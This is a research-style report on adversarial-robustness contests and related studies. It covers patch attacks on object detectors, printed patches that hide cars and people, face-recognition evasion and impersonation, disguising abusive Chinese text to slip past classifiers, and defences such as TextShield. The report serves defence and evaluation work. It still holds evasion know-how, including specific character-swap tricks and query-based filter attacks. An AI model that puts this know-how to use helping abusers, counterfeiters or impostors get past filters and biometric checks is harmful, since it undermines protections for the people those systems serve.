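*Object Hider* (Zhao, Yan and Wei, 2020), from the seventh-placed team, started with solid squares and focused on where to place them. One method used a heatmap of the areas that most affected the detectors' confidence. The other attacked each detector separately with noise across the whole image, found where the noise was strongest, and combined the results by vote to choose locations. The vote also included results from EfficientDet, which was not one of the contest's two known detectors.

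| Version | Heatmap | Voting |
|---|---|---|
| Solid squares | 1,390 | 1,507 |
| Squares thinned into grids | 1,936 | 2,400 |
| Grids in three sizes | 2,713 | 3,071 |

Voting added 117 points to the basic version, while thinning the squares and varying their size together added more than 1,300 with either method. Part of that larger gain came from trying several versions of each attack and keeping the best, so the shape alone contributed less than the table suggests.

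*RPATTACK* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2021), which describes a later attack on the same two known detectors, offers a cleaner comparison. On pictures of sheep, with at most ten patches, random placement scored 1.478 per image out of nearly 4. Placing the changes at the centres of boxes scored 1.803, and following the gradient scored 1.939. When the attack also moved to better locations as it ran and removed pixels that contributed little, the score rose to 3.348. Placement affected the score, but using fewer pixels had a larger effect, partly because the simpler versions had used the whole allowance.

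### Comparing the totals

The published scores are easy to misread because some cover four detectors and others only two. Liu and colleagues' formula adds up the scores from all four. Their results are consistent with this, since an attack using only YOLOv4 scored over 2,500 and no single detector can contribute more than 2,000. Zhao and colleagues add up scores from only the two known detectors, so their maximum is just under 4,000.

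| Place | Method | Shape of changes | Two known detectors | Two hidden detectors | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | EWR-PGD | Selected pixels joined by lines | ? | ? | 3,761 |
| 2 | DPAttack | Stars and grids | 2,999 | ? | ? |
| 4 | Sparse Adversarial Attack | Crosses | 2,784 | 356 | 3,140 |
| 7 | Object Hider | Squares thinned into grids | 2,760 or 3,071 | ? | ? |
| 17 | HNM-PGD | Clusters over sensitive areas | ? | ? | 2,415 |

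It is doubtful that the seventh-placed team scored 3,071 on only two detectors. That would beat the second-placed team's 2,999 on the same detectors. If the team's final total was below the fourth-placed entry's 3,140, it would also have gained at most 69 points from the hidden detectors. Huang and colleagues give Object Hider a score of 2.760 per image, or 2,760 over 1,000 images. This is 311 points below 3,071, and Bao gained a similar 356 points from the hidden detectors, so 3,071 may be a four-detector total.

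### Did the contest expose weak detectors?

The contest showed that YOLOv4 and Faster R-CNN were very easy to fool when the attacker could inspect them. Huang and colleagues later dropped the ten-patch limit and hid more than 99% of the objects in the contest images from each detector by changing 0.42% of the pixels, or about 1,050 per image.

There is much weaker evidence that the patches worked against the hidden detectors. Bao earned 81% of the maximum on YOLOv4 and 59% on Faster R-CNN, but only about 9% on the two hidden detectors. The champions may have done better. They treated 3 to 3.3 points per image as a middling result on the known detectors, which would total about 3,000 to 3,300 points. That would leave roughly 450 to 750 points for the hidden detectors, less than a fifth of the maximum.

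The scoring rule probably made attacks transfer less well to the hidden detectors. Liu and colleagues believed that an attack that changed few pixels was unlikely to work on those detectors. Yet when an image needed few changes to fool the known detectors, they selected only 10 pixels and drew no line between two of them that needed more than 100. On images that needed many changes, they selected 35 and allowed up to 500 per line. An attacker facing an unknown filter would change more pixels, but limiting them made sense under the rules, because extra pixels would certainly lower the score on the known detectors and might gain nothing on the hidden ones.

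How well thin lines work may also depend on how a detector resizes images. YOLOv4 enlarged each image to 608 × 608 pixels and Faster R-CNN to 800 × 800. Entrants could account for this resizing when computing patches for the known detectors, but not for the hidden ones.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, including Yuan He and Hui Xue of Alibaba, later criticised hand-made patterns for being designed without regard to the objects they were meant to hide (*To Make Yourself Invisible with Adversarial Semantic Contours*, 2023). They placed the changes along an object's outline instead. The method beat square patches and the second-placed team's grid on four detectors, but it still used thin lines.

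### From thin lines to printed patches

A seller can upload an altered picture to a marketplace without printing it, so a web of lines is a possible attack there. The lines would be conspicuous, and compression might damage them, but a filter would still have to deal with them. The contest's results are less relevant to cameras. *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022) suggests that sparse attacks should extend to the physical world because they change few pixels, but its example is digital.

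Pixel count is a poor guide to whether a pattern can be worn. Suppose a person 50 centimetres wide spans 100 pixels in an image. A one-pixel line on their clothes would be half a centimetre wide, and at twice the distance it would cover only half a pixel. The contest entries were also computed separately for each photograph, but a printed patch has to work as the person moves and the light changes.

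Researchers who print patches therefore add these requirements to the attack. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, minimised

L(P) = highest confidence + 0.01 · NPS(P) + 2.5 · TV(P).

NPS, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer can't reproduce. TV, or total variation, penalises sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. A row with brightness values of 0, 1, 0 and 1 has a total variation of 3, while a row of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 has a total variation of only 0.9. A web of thin, high-contrast lines would have a high TV. The attack also scaled and rotated the patch at random and varied its colours so it would work under different conditions.

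Woo and Lee tested the patches against YOLOv3, the predecessor of YOLOv4, on cars seen from above. One design was a sheet about 1.2 metres by 0.8 metres on the roof, and another was three strips, each 3.2 metres by 20 centimetres, on the ground around the car. In digital tests, the strips cut the detector's confidence by 85.5% and the roof patch cut it by 72.6%. When printed, the roof patch worked better than the strips. In two comparisons on parked cars in sunlight, seen from about 40 metres up, the detector kept 25% and 29% of its original confidence with the roof patch, and 43% and 75% with the strips.

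The reversal is less dramatic when measured by average precision, which combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. On screen, the roof patch had already lowered average precision to 6.0%, compared with 7.5% for the strips. In a car park filmed from 60 metres, the printed roof patch was also unreliable, leaving the detector with 21% to 75% of its original confidence. Still, the test shows that the best layout on screen may not be the best in print, even when the attacker has full access to the detector.

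Small patches can also hide people from detectors. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), volunteers wore printed patches 24 centimetres square, and detectors failed to find the volunteers despite ordinary changes in pose and camera angle. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes patches that were made using two detectors but also worked on unseen detectors, and that remained effective when printed. Both results suggest that the poor transfer in 2020 came partly from the methods, and that keeping a detector hidden is not enough to protect it.

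How well a patch works still depends heavily on distance, lighting and camera angle. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, photographed 30 printed patches and found that average precision rose from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to 9 metres. Brighter light also weakened the attacks. Defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of straight ahead, where a wearer would most want the patch to work.

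They also tested defences on digital images, using 11 detectors and 13 kinds of attack. With patches and no defence, the detectors had an average precision of 31% on people. The best defence, NutNet, raised this to 77%. PAD reached 76% but took about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a busy marketplace. LGS, an older defence that smooths areas where pixel values change unusually sharply, reached 72% and would probably detect the bright webs from the 2020 contest. But Zheng and colleagues found that attackers can get past many of these defences by designing patches to counter them.

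## Attacks on face recognition and abusive-text filters

A face-recognition system compares faces, so an attacker can try either to avoid being matched or to be matched to someone else. The classifiers and detectors in the other rounds chose from a fixed list of classes, but a face-recognition system can't, because its operator keeps adding people and can't retrain the model for each one.

### How a face becomes a vector

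A neural network turns each photograph of a face into a list of numbers called an embedding. Developers train the network so that two photographs of one person give similar lists and photographs of different people give dissimilar ones. The system stores an embedding for each enrolled person. When someone presents a face, it computes a new embedding and compares the two, usually by their cosine similarity:

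cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖).

Here ‖a‖ is the length of the vector a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The system reports a match if the similarity reaches a threshold.

Many systems scale every embedding to length 1, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings a and b is their dot product. Some of these systems measure the straight-line distance d between the embeddings instead. The two measures are equivalent because d² = 2 − 2cos(a, b), so a distance limit of 1.0 is the same as a similarity threshold of 0.5.

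Suppose embeddings have only three numbers and the threshold is 0.5. Anna's stored embedding is (1, 0, 0) and Ben's is (0, 0, 1). The table shows a new photograph of Anna before and after two attacks.

| Photograph of Anna | Embedding | Similarity to Anna | Similarity to Ben | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | (0.80, 0.60, 0) | 0.80 | 0 | matches Anna |
| Altered to evade | (0.28, 0.96, 0) | 0.28 | 0 | matches nobody |
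| Altered to impersonate | (0.48, 0.60, 0.64) | 0.48 | 0.64 | matches Ben |

Evasion is like an untargeted attack on a classifier, because the embedding can move in any direction that takes it far enough from Anna's. Impersonation is targeted, because the embedding has to move close to one particular point. In this example, the embedding must turn by at least 23 degrees to stop matching Anna and by at least 30 to match Ben. A banned seller opening a second account wants to evade a match, while a thief trying to get into someone else's account wants to impersonate the owner.

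### The face round and its precedents

Alibaba's face-recognition round was probably the first in the series, but little about it is documented. Its dataset, noise limit and scoring rule are unconfirmed, as is whether entrants had to evade a match or impersonate someone.

A contest in Moscow in June 2018 gives some idea of what such a task involves. According to *Perceptual Quality-preserving Black-Box Attack against Deep Learning Image Classifiers* (2019), a hidden system converted each 112-by-112-pixel photograph into an embedding, a vector of 512 numbers with length 1. The attacker added noise to the photograph to bring its embedding close to those of a chosen person. On a replica of the system, one query attack failed most of the time and another succeeded in only 64% of attempts, even with a distance limit of 1.0 between embeddings, which is too lenient for reliable identification.

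Alibaba's partners at Tsinghua had also studied face recognition. *Efficient Decision-Based Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Dong, Su and colleagues, 2019) assumes an attacker who can send photographs to the system but learns only its final decision, not an embedding or similarity score, which is closer to what someone at a face-recognition gate would see.

### Attack and defence in 2025

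*Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025* (Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent and much better documented competition, held at the International Joint Conference on Biometrics, in which the organisers made the attacks and entrants built the defences. The organisers used the open model ArcFace as a surrogate, so every gradient attack had to transfer to a different model. They gave entrants examples of ten kinds of attack, then tested the defences on four kinds, three of them new.

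One task was to detect altered photographs. The best detector missed 0.19% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 3.47% of the genuine photographs. A detector from Team-Roma, which placed third, missed 8.73% of the attacks but wrongly flagged only 0.43% of the genuine photographs. If a service checked a million genuine photographs a day and received 100 attacks, the best detector would catch nearly all the attacks but raise 34,700 false alarms, while Team-Roma's would catch about 91 and raise 4,300. A service that sees few attacks might well prefer Team-Roma's detector.

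The other task was to recognise people correctly despite the alterations. The table gives attack success rates against the two leading teams' models.

| Attack | Goal | Team-Roma | Gradient Ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI-FGSM (gradients from several scaled copies) | Impersonate | 6.1% | 10.9% |
| SI-FGSM | Evade | 14.0% | 20.8% |
| PI-FGSM (noise in small patches) | Impersonate | 19.8% | 13.9% |
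| PI-FGSM | Evade | 40.6% | 27.6% |
| Grid of black lines | Evade | 71.1% | 73.2% |
| Changes to the most significant bits of pixel values | Evade | 81.8% | 99.95% |

Team-Roma's defence was simply to blur each photograph slightly before recognising it. Gradient Ascent used a large image-restoration network to remove the noise and did worse overall. Blurring may deserve only part of the credit, because Team-Roma also started with a better recogniser. Its equal error rate on unaltered photographs was 4.1%, compared with 12.9% for Gradient Ascent. (This is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common.)

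Evasion was about twice as likely to succeed as impersonation when the same attack was used for both. Tremoço and colleagues report that impersonation was harder against every team, but in their own figures it succeeded more often than evasion against the last-placed model, about 47% of the time compared with about 41%. That model had an equal error rate of 39% on unaltered photographs, not far from guessing, so its results are weak evidence about which goal is harder and about adversarial training, which its developers had used.

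The two most successful attacks used no gradients and damaged the picture so visibly that any person checking it would notice. A damaged photograph helps someone who wants to stay out of a search, but not someone who needs a match to get through a gate. Subtler attacks are also getting better. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is among the efforts to make them work on unseen models.

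### Why pixel methods fail on text

An attacker can brighten a pixel from 120 to 121 without anyone seeing the difference, but cannot change a character by a similarly small amount. A computer stores 道 ("way") as a position in a long list, and the next position holds a different character with a different meaning. The attacker can use gradients to find which way to move a character's embedding, but the resulting point usually corresponds to no character, so the attacker has to search through possible replacements.

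A reader can also see every replacement, so a budget like ε makes no sense. What the attacker has to preserve is the meaning. 程 (2023), in *单词级文本对抗攻击* ("Word-Level Adversarial Attacks on Text"), slides by a master's student at the Beijing Institute of Technology, writes the condition as

sim(x, x′) > ℓ,

where x is the original message, x′ is the altered one and ℓ is a chosen limit. A neural network turns both sentences into vectors, and sim is their cosine similarity. The measure is the same one that face recognition uses, but here it restricts the attacker. It is an imperfect check, since an unusual spelling can confuse the network that computes the similarity as well as the filter.

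### Round 3

In round 3, entrants rewrote abusive Chinese messages to get past a filter while keeping the insult understandable to readers. 程 uses the contest as an example of getting around a sensitive-word filter without softening the abuse.

The scoring rule and target models are unconfirmed. For the twelfth-placed entrant's code, the Kandi catalogue lists functions that transform words by rule, calculate a probability for each candidate, and run an attack on the resulting text. The code also loads FastText, a small, fast text classifier, and BERT, a larger language model. The entrant apparently generated many rewrites and used these models to choose among them. The models may have been surrogates for the hidden filters, as in a transfer attack on images, so the code doesn't show which models the competition targeted.

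Alibaba had a practical reason to want such entries. With Zhejiang University and two other universities, it had developed a defence called *TextShield*. The paper describing it (Li, Du and colleagues, 2020) notes that nobody had yet built an automatic attack for Chinese text, and that collecting disguised messages by hand was slow and costly. A public contest could produce many of these messages. Whether Alibaba used the entries to train its filters is unconfirmed.

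### Sound, shape and spacing

Writers can disguise a Chinese word in many ways. They can replace a character with one that sounds the same, such as 再 ("again") for 在 ("at"), both pronounced *zài*, or with one that looks similar, such as 已 ("already") for 己 ("self"), which differs in the length of one stroke. They can also spell the word in Latin letters, use the traditional form of a simplified character, or insert stray symbols. Readers can still recognize most words disguised in these ways, but the altered text is unfamiliar to a filter trained only on standard spellings.

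Li and colleagues identified six types of change that covered more than 98% of the real disguised messages they studied. Stray characters and Latin spellings were the most common. Traditional characters were less common, probably because online filters already convert them to simplified ones.

Spelling correction works less well in Chinese than in English. A program can spot most English misspellings because they are not words, but a wrong Chinese character is still a real character and is wrong only as part of a particular word. Chinese also has no spaces between words, so the program must work out where each word begins. Two spelling correctors that Li and colleagues tested wrongly changed some ordinary insults, which made the filters less accurate on undisguised messages.

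### TextShield

TextShield processes a message in three steps:

1. **Translation.** A translation network rewrites the disguised text as ordinary Chinese. Li and colleagues trained it on 2 million pairs of altered and original sentences for each task, half from film reviews and half from the abusive or pornographic messages and the normal ones collected with them.
2. **Three embeddings.** The model represents every character by its meaning, shape and sound. For shape, it draws the character as a picture of 24 by 24 pixels and runs a small image network on it. For sound, it uses the character's spelling in Pinyin, the standard romanisation.
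3. **Classification.** The model combines the three embeddings and decides whether the message is toxic.

If someone swaps a character for another with the same pronunciation, the first two embeddings change but the third stays the same. The classifier can therefore still recognise the word when the translator fails to correct the swap, as often happens. In abusive messages, the translator corrected over 60% of stray insertions but under 20% of swaps between characters that sound alike.

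The table gives abuse-detection results for one type of classifier, TextCNN. The disguised messages are real messages with at most one word altered. In the last column, the attacker can query the whole system, including the defence, and see its confidence after each try.

| Defence | Accuracy on ordinary messages | Accuracy on disguised messages | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 48.8% | 86.0% |
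| Pycorrector (spelling) | 84% | 49.1% | 83.0% |
| Baidu TextCorrector (spelling) | 85% | 49.8% | 78.6% |
| Three embeddings | 87% | 71.4% | 62.2% |
| Translation | 87% | 85.7% | 37.5% |
| Translation and three embeddings | 88% | 92.2% | 21.9% |

Translation contributes more to the defence than the embeddings do, and the full system barely reduces accuracy on ordinary messages. Li and colleagues also tested the full system on messages that had fooled the undefended classifier, and only 8.8% succeeded. That is less than half the success rate of the adaptive attack, so this test alone would have overstated the defence's strength.

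Even the 21.9% figure probably understates how often a determined abuser would succeed. The attack program made the same six types of change that Li and colleagues used to create the translator's training pairs, but people can invent others. The tests also allowed at most four altered words per message and gave the attacker no access to the system's gradients.

The researchers ran the same attack on four commercial filters. It succeeded on 86.8% of abusive messages against Alibaba's GreenNet, 88.8% against Huawei's service, 90.3% against Netease's and 93.8% against Baidu's. Alibaba's filter was the least vulnerable of the four on abusive messages but the second most vulnerable on pornographic ones, at 88.4%. All four did much worse than TextShield, though TextShield had the advantage of training on messages from the same collection as the test. Li and colleagues were integrating TextShield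 into GreenNet at the time, which is more direct evidence of research reaching an Alibaba product than anything known about round 3.

After TextShield, an Alibaba follow-up, *Enhancing Model Robustness By Incorporating Adversarial Knowledge Into Semantic Representation* (2021), still described defence against such attacks in Chinese as unsolved. *Chain Association-based Attacking and Shielding Natural Language Processing Systems* (2024) reports an attack that cut the accuracy of Baidu's offensive-text filter from 96.4% to 25.2%. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined changes in shape, sound and meaning, and fooled classifiers based on BERT and its successor RoBERTa in 33.2% to 65.8% of attempts. Adversarial training on the altered texts made the models more robust.

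Abusers can also imply an insult without using any insulting words. *Harder to Defend* (2026) describes a language model trained to write implied abuse in Chinese, and its messages got past detectors 59% of the time on average. A translator like TextShield's can't help much with these messages, because there is no disguised word to restore.

### The dual-use objection

Publishing ways to evade a filter may help the people it is meant to stop. This objection is stronger for text than for images, because anyone can copy an altered spelling, while a pixel attack requires software and a surrogate model.

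Researchers usually reply that attacks are a form of testing. Dong and colleagues argue that attacks can reveal a model's weaknesses before anyone deploys it. *An efficient black-box attack in real-world scenarios*, a research project at SRIBD, an institute in Shenzhen, similarly justifies attacks on the kind of services Tencent sells. The attack would serve as a baseline for security tests, and the researchers would then design a defence. The organisers of the 2017 NIPS contest wanted to raise awareness and encourage new methods. The contest's best defence correctly classified 95% of all the entrants' adversarial images (*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition*).

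The reply is fairly convincing for lists of spelling tricks. Li and colleagues took their six types from tricks that users had already adopted, so abusers learned little from the list, while Alibaba got a better filter. Automated attacks are harder to defend on these grounds. The program that Li and colleagues adapted finds the words that most affect a filter's decision and tries replacements until the message passes. It needed about 40 queries per abusive message against GreenNet, which is few enough for a patient spammer and probably far fewer than a person would need by trial and error.

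A company can make such programs less useful by limiting queries and hiding the filter's confidence scores. The 2024 attack on Baidu's filter needed a score at every step, which is partly why its developers found it hard to apply directly to large language models. But hiding scores is only a partial remedy. The face attack by Dong and colleagues used only the system's decisions, and in *Harder to Defend*, removing the detectors' feedback from the attacker's training lowered its success rate only from 59% to 53%.

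The objection also assumes that the filter should block what it targets. Filters in China enforce state content rules as well as rules against abuse, and researchers' wording reflects this. The Alibaba follow-up to TextShield refers to users evading "censorship systems". 程 says the language model's task is to keep order online by finding sensitive words and "harmonising" them, a common Chinese euphemism for censoring. In Chinese, Li and colleagues tested TextShield only on abuse and pornography, but nothing in its design is specific to either, and a version of it also protected classifiers that sorted English film reviews by sentiment. With different training pairs, the same translator could restore a disguised political phrase. A published attack can therefore help someone evade political censorship, and a published defence can help the state enforce it. Researchers who justify attacks as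 security testing treat every evasion as a flaw to fix, even when the message should not have been blocked.

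## Rounds that asked for defences

In at least three of the Tianchi contests, entrants submitted a defence, either a model or a set of training images, and the organisers supplied the attacks. A score in these contests is weaker evidence than one in an attack contest, because a defence that withstands the organisers' attacks may still fail against a stronger attack. The score depends on which attacks the organisers chose and what the attackers knew about the defence.

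### The IJCAI-19 defence track

In the forerunner's defence track, entrants submitted classifiers for product photographs in 110 categories. The organisers tested them on 550 images under black-box attacks. *Adversarial Defense by Suppressing High-frequency Components* (2019) describes the entry that came fifth. It gives the number of photographs in the contest as about 11,000, but the figure in IJCAI's proposal was 110,000. The organisers may have released fewer than they planned, or one of the figures may be a misprint.

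The fifth-placed team believed that ordinary classifiers rely too heavily on texture, which small high-frequency changes easily disturb. It therefore used a Fourier transform to filter out each image's high frequencies before passing the image to the classifier. The team also used adversarial training.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No defence | 2.04 |
| Adversarial training | 9.99 |
| Frequency filter | 14.97 |
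| Both | 19.05 |
| Both, with several models combined | 19.75 |

A correct answer apparently earned more points the further the attacker had changed the image, and a wrong answer earned none. The winner scored 20.13 (not a percentage), only 0.38 more than the fifth-placed team. The winner's method is unconfirmed.

The filter alone beat adversarial training, which is surprising because adversarial training has a much better record against white-box attacks. The most likely explanation is that the attacks did not take the filter into account. Much of their noise was probably fine detail, which the filter removed. An attacker who knew about the filter could put the noise in the low frequencies, which the filter keeps. The filter is also differentiable, so PGD could find such noise by following the gradient through it. The contest had no such attacker, so its scores don't measure how much of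 the filter's advantage would remain against one.

### Logos in product photographs

Jia, Wei and colleagues (2021), who came second in the 2021 logo contest, describe it as the seventh round of the series in *An Effective and Robust Detector for Logo Detection*. The two CVPR contests were both numbered six, so the forged-image contest was most likely the fifth. The rules and results of the forged-image contest are unconfirmed.

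The task was closer to Alibaba's own work than most of the other rounds were. Counterfeit sellers alter their photographs so that brand-protection software misses the logo. The training data, 584,920 images with 1,303,563 marked logos, came from Open Brands, a collection that Yuan He, Hui Xue and other Alibaba staff had built.

The task was difficult even without attacks, because the average logo covered less than 1% of its picture and many of the 515 classes had few examples. The organisers also altered the test images, often so heavily that the changes were obvious. They scored entries by mean average precision (mAP), which weights all classes equally, so a rare brand counted as much as a common one.

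Jia and colleagues built their detector in five steps:

1. **Repeated looks.** They started with Cascade R-CNN, which refines each candidate box in several stages. They combined it with DetectoRS, which feeds an image's features back through the network and lets its filters cover a wider or narrower area.
2. **Several image sizes.** They trained and tested with the shorter side of the image at 800 to 1,100 pixels. Enlarging a picture makes small logos easier to find, and resizing can also break up a finely tuned perturbation.
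3. **A loss that protects rare classes.** They used equalization loss v2, explained below.
4. **Augmentation.** They added copies of training images with noise, rain, fog or blur.
5. **Softer removal of duplicates.** Instead of discarding boxes that overlap the most confident one, they lowered the confidence of those boxes.

The usual loss raises the score of the correct brand and lowers the scores of all the others. A rare brand's score is therefore lowered far more often than it is raised, and the detector hardly learns to report it. Equalization loss v2 tracks the ratio g of the accumulated upward pushes to the accumulated downward pushes for each class. It then multiplies new upward pushes by 1 + 4(1 − f(g)) and new downward pushes by f(g), where

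f(g) = 1 / (1 + e^(−12(g − 0.8))).

For a rare brand with g = 0.2, f(g) is about 0.0007, so upward pushes count five times as much as before and downward pushes hardly count. For a well-represented brand with g = 1, the weighting is almost normal, with multipliers of 1.33 for upward pushes and 0.92 for downward pushes.

The rare-class loss also improved performance the most in the team's tests, by about 16.1%. DetectoRS added about 8%, and using several image sizes added about 3.9%. Augmentation, the only step aimed purely at resisting disturbances, added less than any of these. Jia and colleagues don't specify whether the figures are percentage points or relative gains. They call their noisy and foggy training images adversarial examples, but they didn't create them by attacking a model.

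Jia and colleagues ran all these comparisons on the disturbed test set of 50,472 images, so robustness can't be separated from ordinary accuracy in their results. If one detector scores 50 on clean photographs and 40 on disturbed ones, and another scores 66 and 56, the second is 16 points better on the disturbed test even though disturbance lowers both scores by 10 points. The gain from the rare-class loss could come entirely from better ordinary accuracy, since a detector that has learned to recognise a rare brand will find it more often in any picture. They also credit the use of several image sizes with improving robustness, which is plausible, but the same step helps with small logos, and the two effects can't be separated with their test.

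Chen and colleagues, who placed fifth, used a simpler detector, Faster R-CNN. *Deep Learning for Logo Detection* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2022) lists two losses for rare classes in this entry, equalization loss v2 and Seesaw loss. For robustness, Chen and colleagues made altered copies of the training images in advance and randomly substituted them for the originals during training. Some copies took their style from other training images. The code repository gives one score for each stage of the contest, but none for the separate components.

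Comparing the stages gives a rough idea of how much the disturbances lowered scores. Chen and colleagues' score fell 3.4 points, from 64.64 in the preliminary stage to 61.26 in the final. The winner's score fell 6.4 points, from 70.24 on the first leaderboard to 63.88 on the second, which contained adversarial images. Both falls are modest, but the test images changed between stages, and Chen and colleagues also changed their model. Jia and colleagues' published score of 65.08 is higher than the winner's second score, so it probably comes from the first leaderboard.

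Hou and colleagues describe four of the contest's entries, all of which used equalization loss v2 and augmentation. They classify all four as methods for detecting rare logos, and three as methods for detecting small logos too. Those two problems seem to be what the contest mainly tested.

### Choosing the training data

In round 8, the contest on data-centric robust learning, entrants supplied the training images. According to AAAI, the organisers trained ResNet50 and DenseNet121 on those images in the first stage. The second stage used two different networks, and teams could change only training settings such as the learning rate. Each dataset therefore had to work on networks the team had not tuned it for. The private test set mixed ordinary CIFAR-10 images with adversarial examples and corrupted images.

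These rules excluded normal adversarial training, which recomputes the attack as the model learns. A dataset can contain only adversarial examples made in advance against some other model. A network trained on them may learn to resist those particular changes and remain vulnerable to new ones.

Liu and colleagues at Huazhong University, who came eighth, tested one kind of alteration at a time on the second-stage networks, WideResNet and PreActResNet18. The table shows their results averaged over the two networks.

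| Training images | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 99.2% | 62.3% | 37.6% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.7% | 69.8% | 64.7% | 76.1% |
| Black and white specks | 97.0% | 72.1% | 53.7% | 74.3% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 80.4% | 52.0% | 79.6% | 70.6% |
| PGD, 16/255 | 52.4% | 40.7% | 70.7% | 54.6% |
| FGSM, 8/255 | 42.0% | 27.4% | 31.1% | 33.5% |

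Training on PGD images gave the best protection against the contest's adversarial examples, but training on plain noise gave the best average. The noise also raised accuracy on adversarial examples from 38% to 65%, although it involved no attack. This suggests the test's adversarial examples were fragile. The organisers had made them on an ensemble of models and transferred them, so even training on random noise could weaken many of them. Such training would probably do little against a white-box attack, which usually defeats models without adversarial training.

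The best of the team's ten mixtures had 10,000 images with Gaussian noise, 10,000 with specks and 30,000 with PGD changes of 8/255. Periodically resetting the learning rate to a high value added another 2% to 3%.

Zhong and colleagues of the Harbin Institute of Technology, who placed fourth in the second stage, used a very different mixture of 40,000 corrupted images and 10,000 adversarial ones, with no clean images. They made the adversarial images using techniques attackers had used in the ImageNet contest, namely momentum, blurring, random resizing and ensembles. They left out clean images partly because these made up only 4.55% of the second-stage test.

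Liu and colleagues describe a test with 18 types of corruption and three attack settings, which together with the clean images make 22 groups. If the groups were of equal size, clean images made up about 5% of the test, adversarial examples about 14% and corrupted images about 82%. Both teams' papers weight clean, corrupted and adversarial accuracy equally, but AAAI describes a single classification rate over the test set. If each image counted equally, the contest mainly rewarded resistance to ordinary corruption.

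Zhong and colleagues' data raised WideResNet's accuracy from 34% to 62% on adversarial examples and from 61% to 90% on corrupted images, while clean accuracy fell from 99% to 96%. MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones, improved much less on adversarial examples, from 43% to 47%. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the best methods that change the model or its training still produce larger gains.

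The first-stage scores may also be inflated. Zhong and colleagues scored 98.96 in the first stage and 85.19 in the second, compared with 75.23 and 63.31 for the unaltered data. They had started with all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images, including the 10,000 in its standard test set, and removed 10,000 at random. About five-sixths of the standard test images would have remained in their data, and some of the private test came from the same standard test set. In AAAI's rules, the organisers said only that they did "not recommend" using those images. They changed the private test for the second stage, but Liu and colleagues say the new one also came from CIFAR-10's test images. A network trained on an image has an unfair advantage on an altered version of it, so part of the measured robustness may have come from memorising images.

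The winners, Wang and Fang, combined corrupted images with adversarial examples made against a separate "teacher" model. Their code installs RobustBench, so the teacher may have been one of its defended classifiers. The code doesn't show how much each part contributed.

### When the attacker can adapt

The 2017 NIPS contest had already ranked defences against attacks from many teams. Tsinghua's winning entry, described in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), removed perturbations before classifying an image. Its developers trained it on 14 kinds of attack, and the organisers tested it on 156 attacks from the contest. The test was broad, but this format favours a team that correctly guesses what its rivals will submit, whereas a real attacker can study a defence after its release.

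A high rank against fixed attacks can still reflect real robustness. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes an adversarially trained network that won a 2018 contest with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attackers. In its developers' white-box tests on ImageNet, the network kept 55.7% accuracy under 10 steps of PGD and 42.6% under 2,000. These figures aren't directly comparable with the contest's because the images differed, but they show that the defence didn't depend on keeping the network secret.

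Other defences weaken much more when the attacker adapts. *Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks* (2024) tested a defence for trackers, which follow an object through a video by comparing each frame with a reference picture of that object. The table shows the tracker's success score, where higher is better.

| Part attacked and defended | No defence | Defence, fixed attack | Defence, adaptive attack |
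|---|---|---|---|
| Reference picture | 0.527 | 0.665 | 0.650 |
| Video frames | 0.349 | 0.561 | 0.461 |
| Both | 0.324 | 0.559 | 0.403 |

Defending both parts gave the largest gain against the fixed attack, 0.235, but the smallest against the adaptive one, 0.079. Defending only the reference picture gave the smallest gain against the fixed attack and the largest against the adaptive one. The attacks also differed between rows, so these results don't reliably rank the three defences. They do show that a defence's gain against a fixed attack can be a poor guide to its gain against an attacker who knows about the defence.

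Contest organisers can let attackers adapt to the defences, as in the *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, where attackers could query the defended models and see their final decisions. Yinpeng Dong co-wrote the report on that contest before helping to organise Alibaba's, so the partnership knew of the format. Brown and colleagues proposed going further by paying people to break particular defences. A new defence would first have to withstand every adversarial example already submitted. Its developers could then put up the attackers' prize and get the money back if nobody broke the defence.

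Attacking thousands of entries this way would be impractical, but round 8 had only 50 finalists with two networks each. Alibaba and Tsinghua also had strong white-box attacks from round 6, which were required to process 15 models in three hours. At that pace, testing all 100 finalist networks would have taken about 20 hours. It is unconfirmed whether the organisers ran such a test.

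## How Chinese technology companies organised robustness research before 2023

Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and JD also worked on adversarial examples before 2023, but apparently none of them ran a contest series like Alibaba's. Baidu and Huawei released toolkits for attacking and defending models. Tencent researchers gave talks, and JD researchers worked on captchas. RealAI, the Tsinghua-linked company that helped organise Alibaba's 2021 contests, later ran another contest with state bodies.

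Question marks in the table again mark inferences and unconfirmed details.

| Company | Unit | Output | Outside partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Alibaba Security, including its Turing Lab | Contests, captchas, TextShield, vision models, EasyRobust | Tsinghua, Zhejiang University, EPFL in Switzerland and others |
| Baidu | X-Lab | AdvBox, Perceptron | none on the AdvBox paper |
| Huawei | ? | MindArmour | ? |
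| Tencent | Yunding Lab; Blade Team? | Talks, contest entries | ? |
| JD | JD AI Research | Text captchas | IBM Research, UCLA, Xi'an Jiaotong University |
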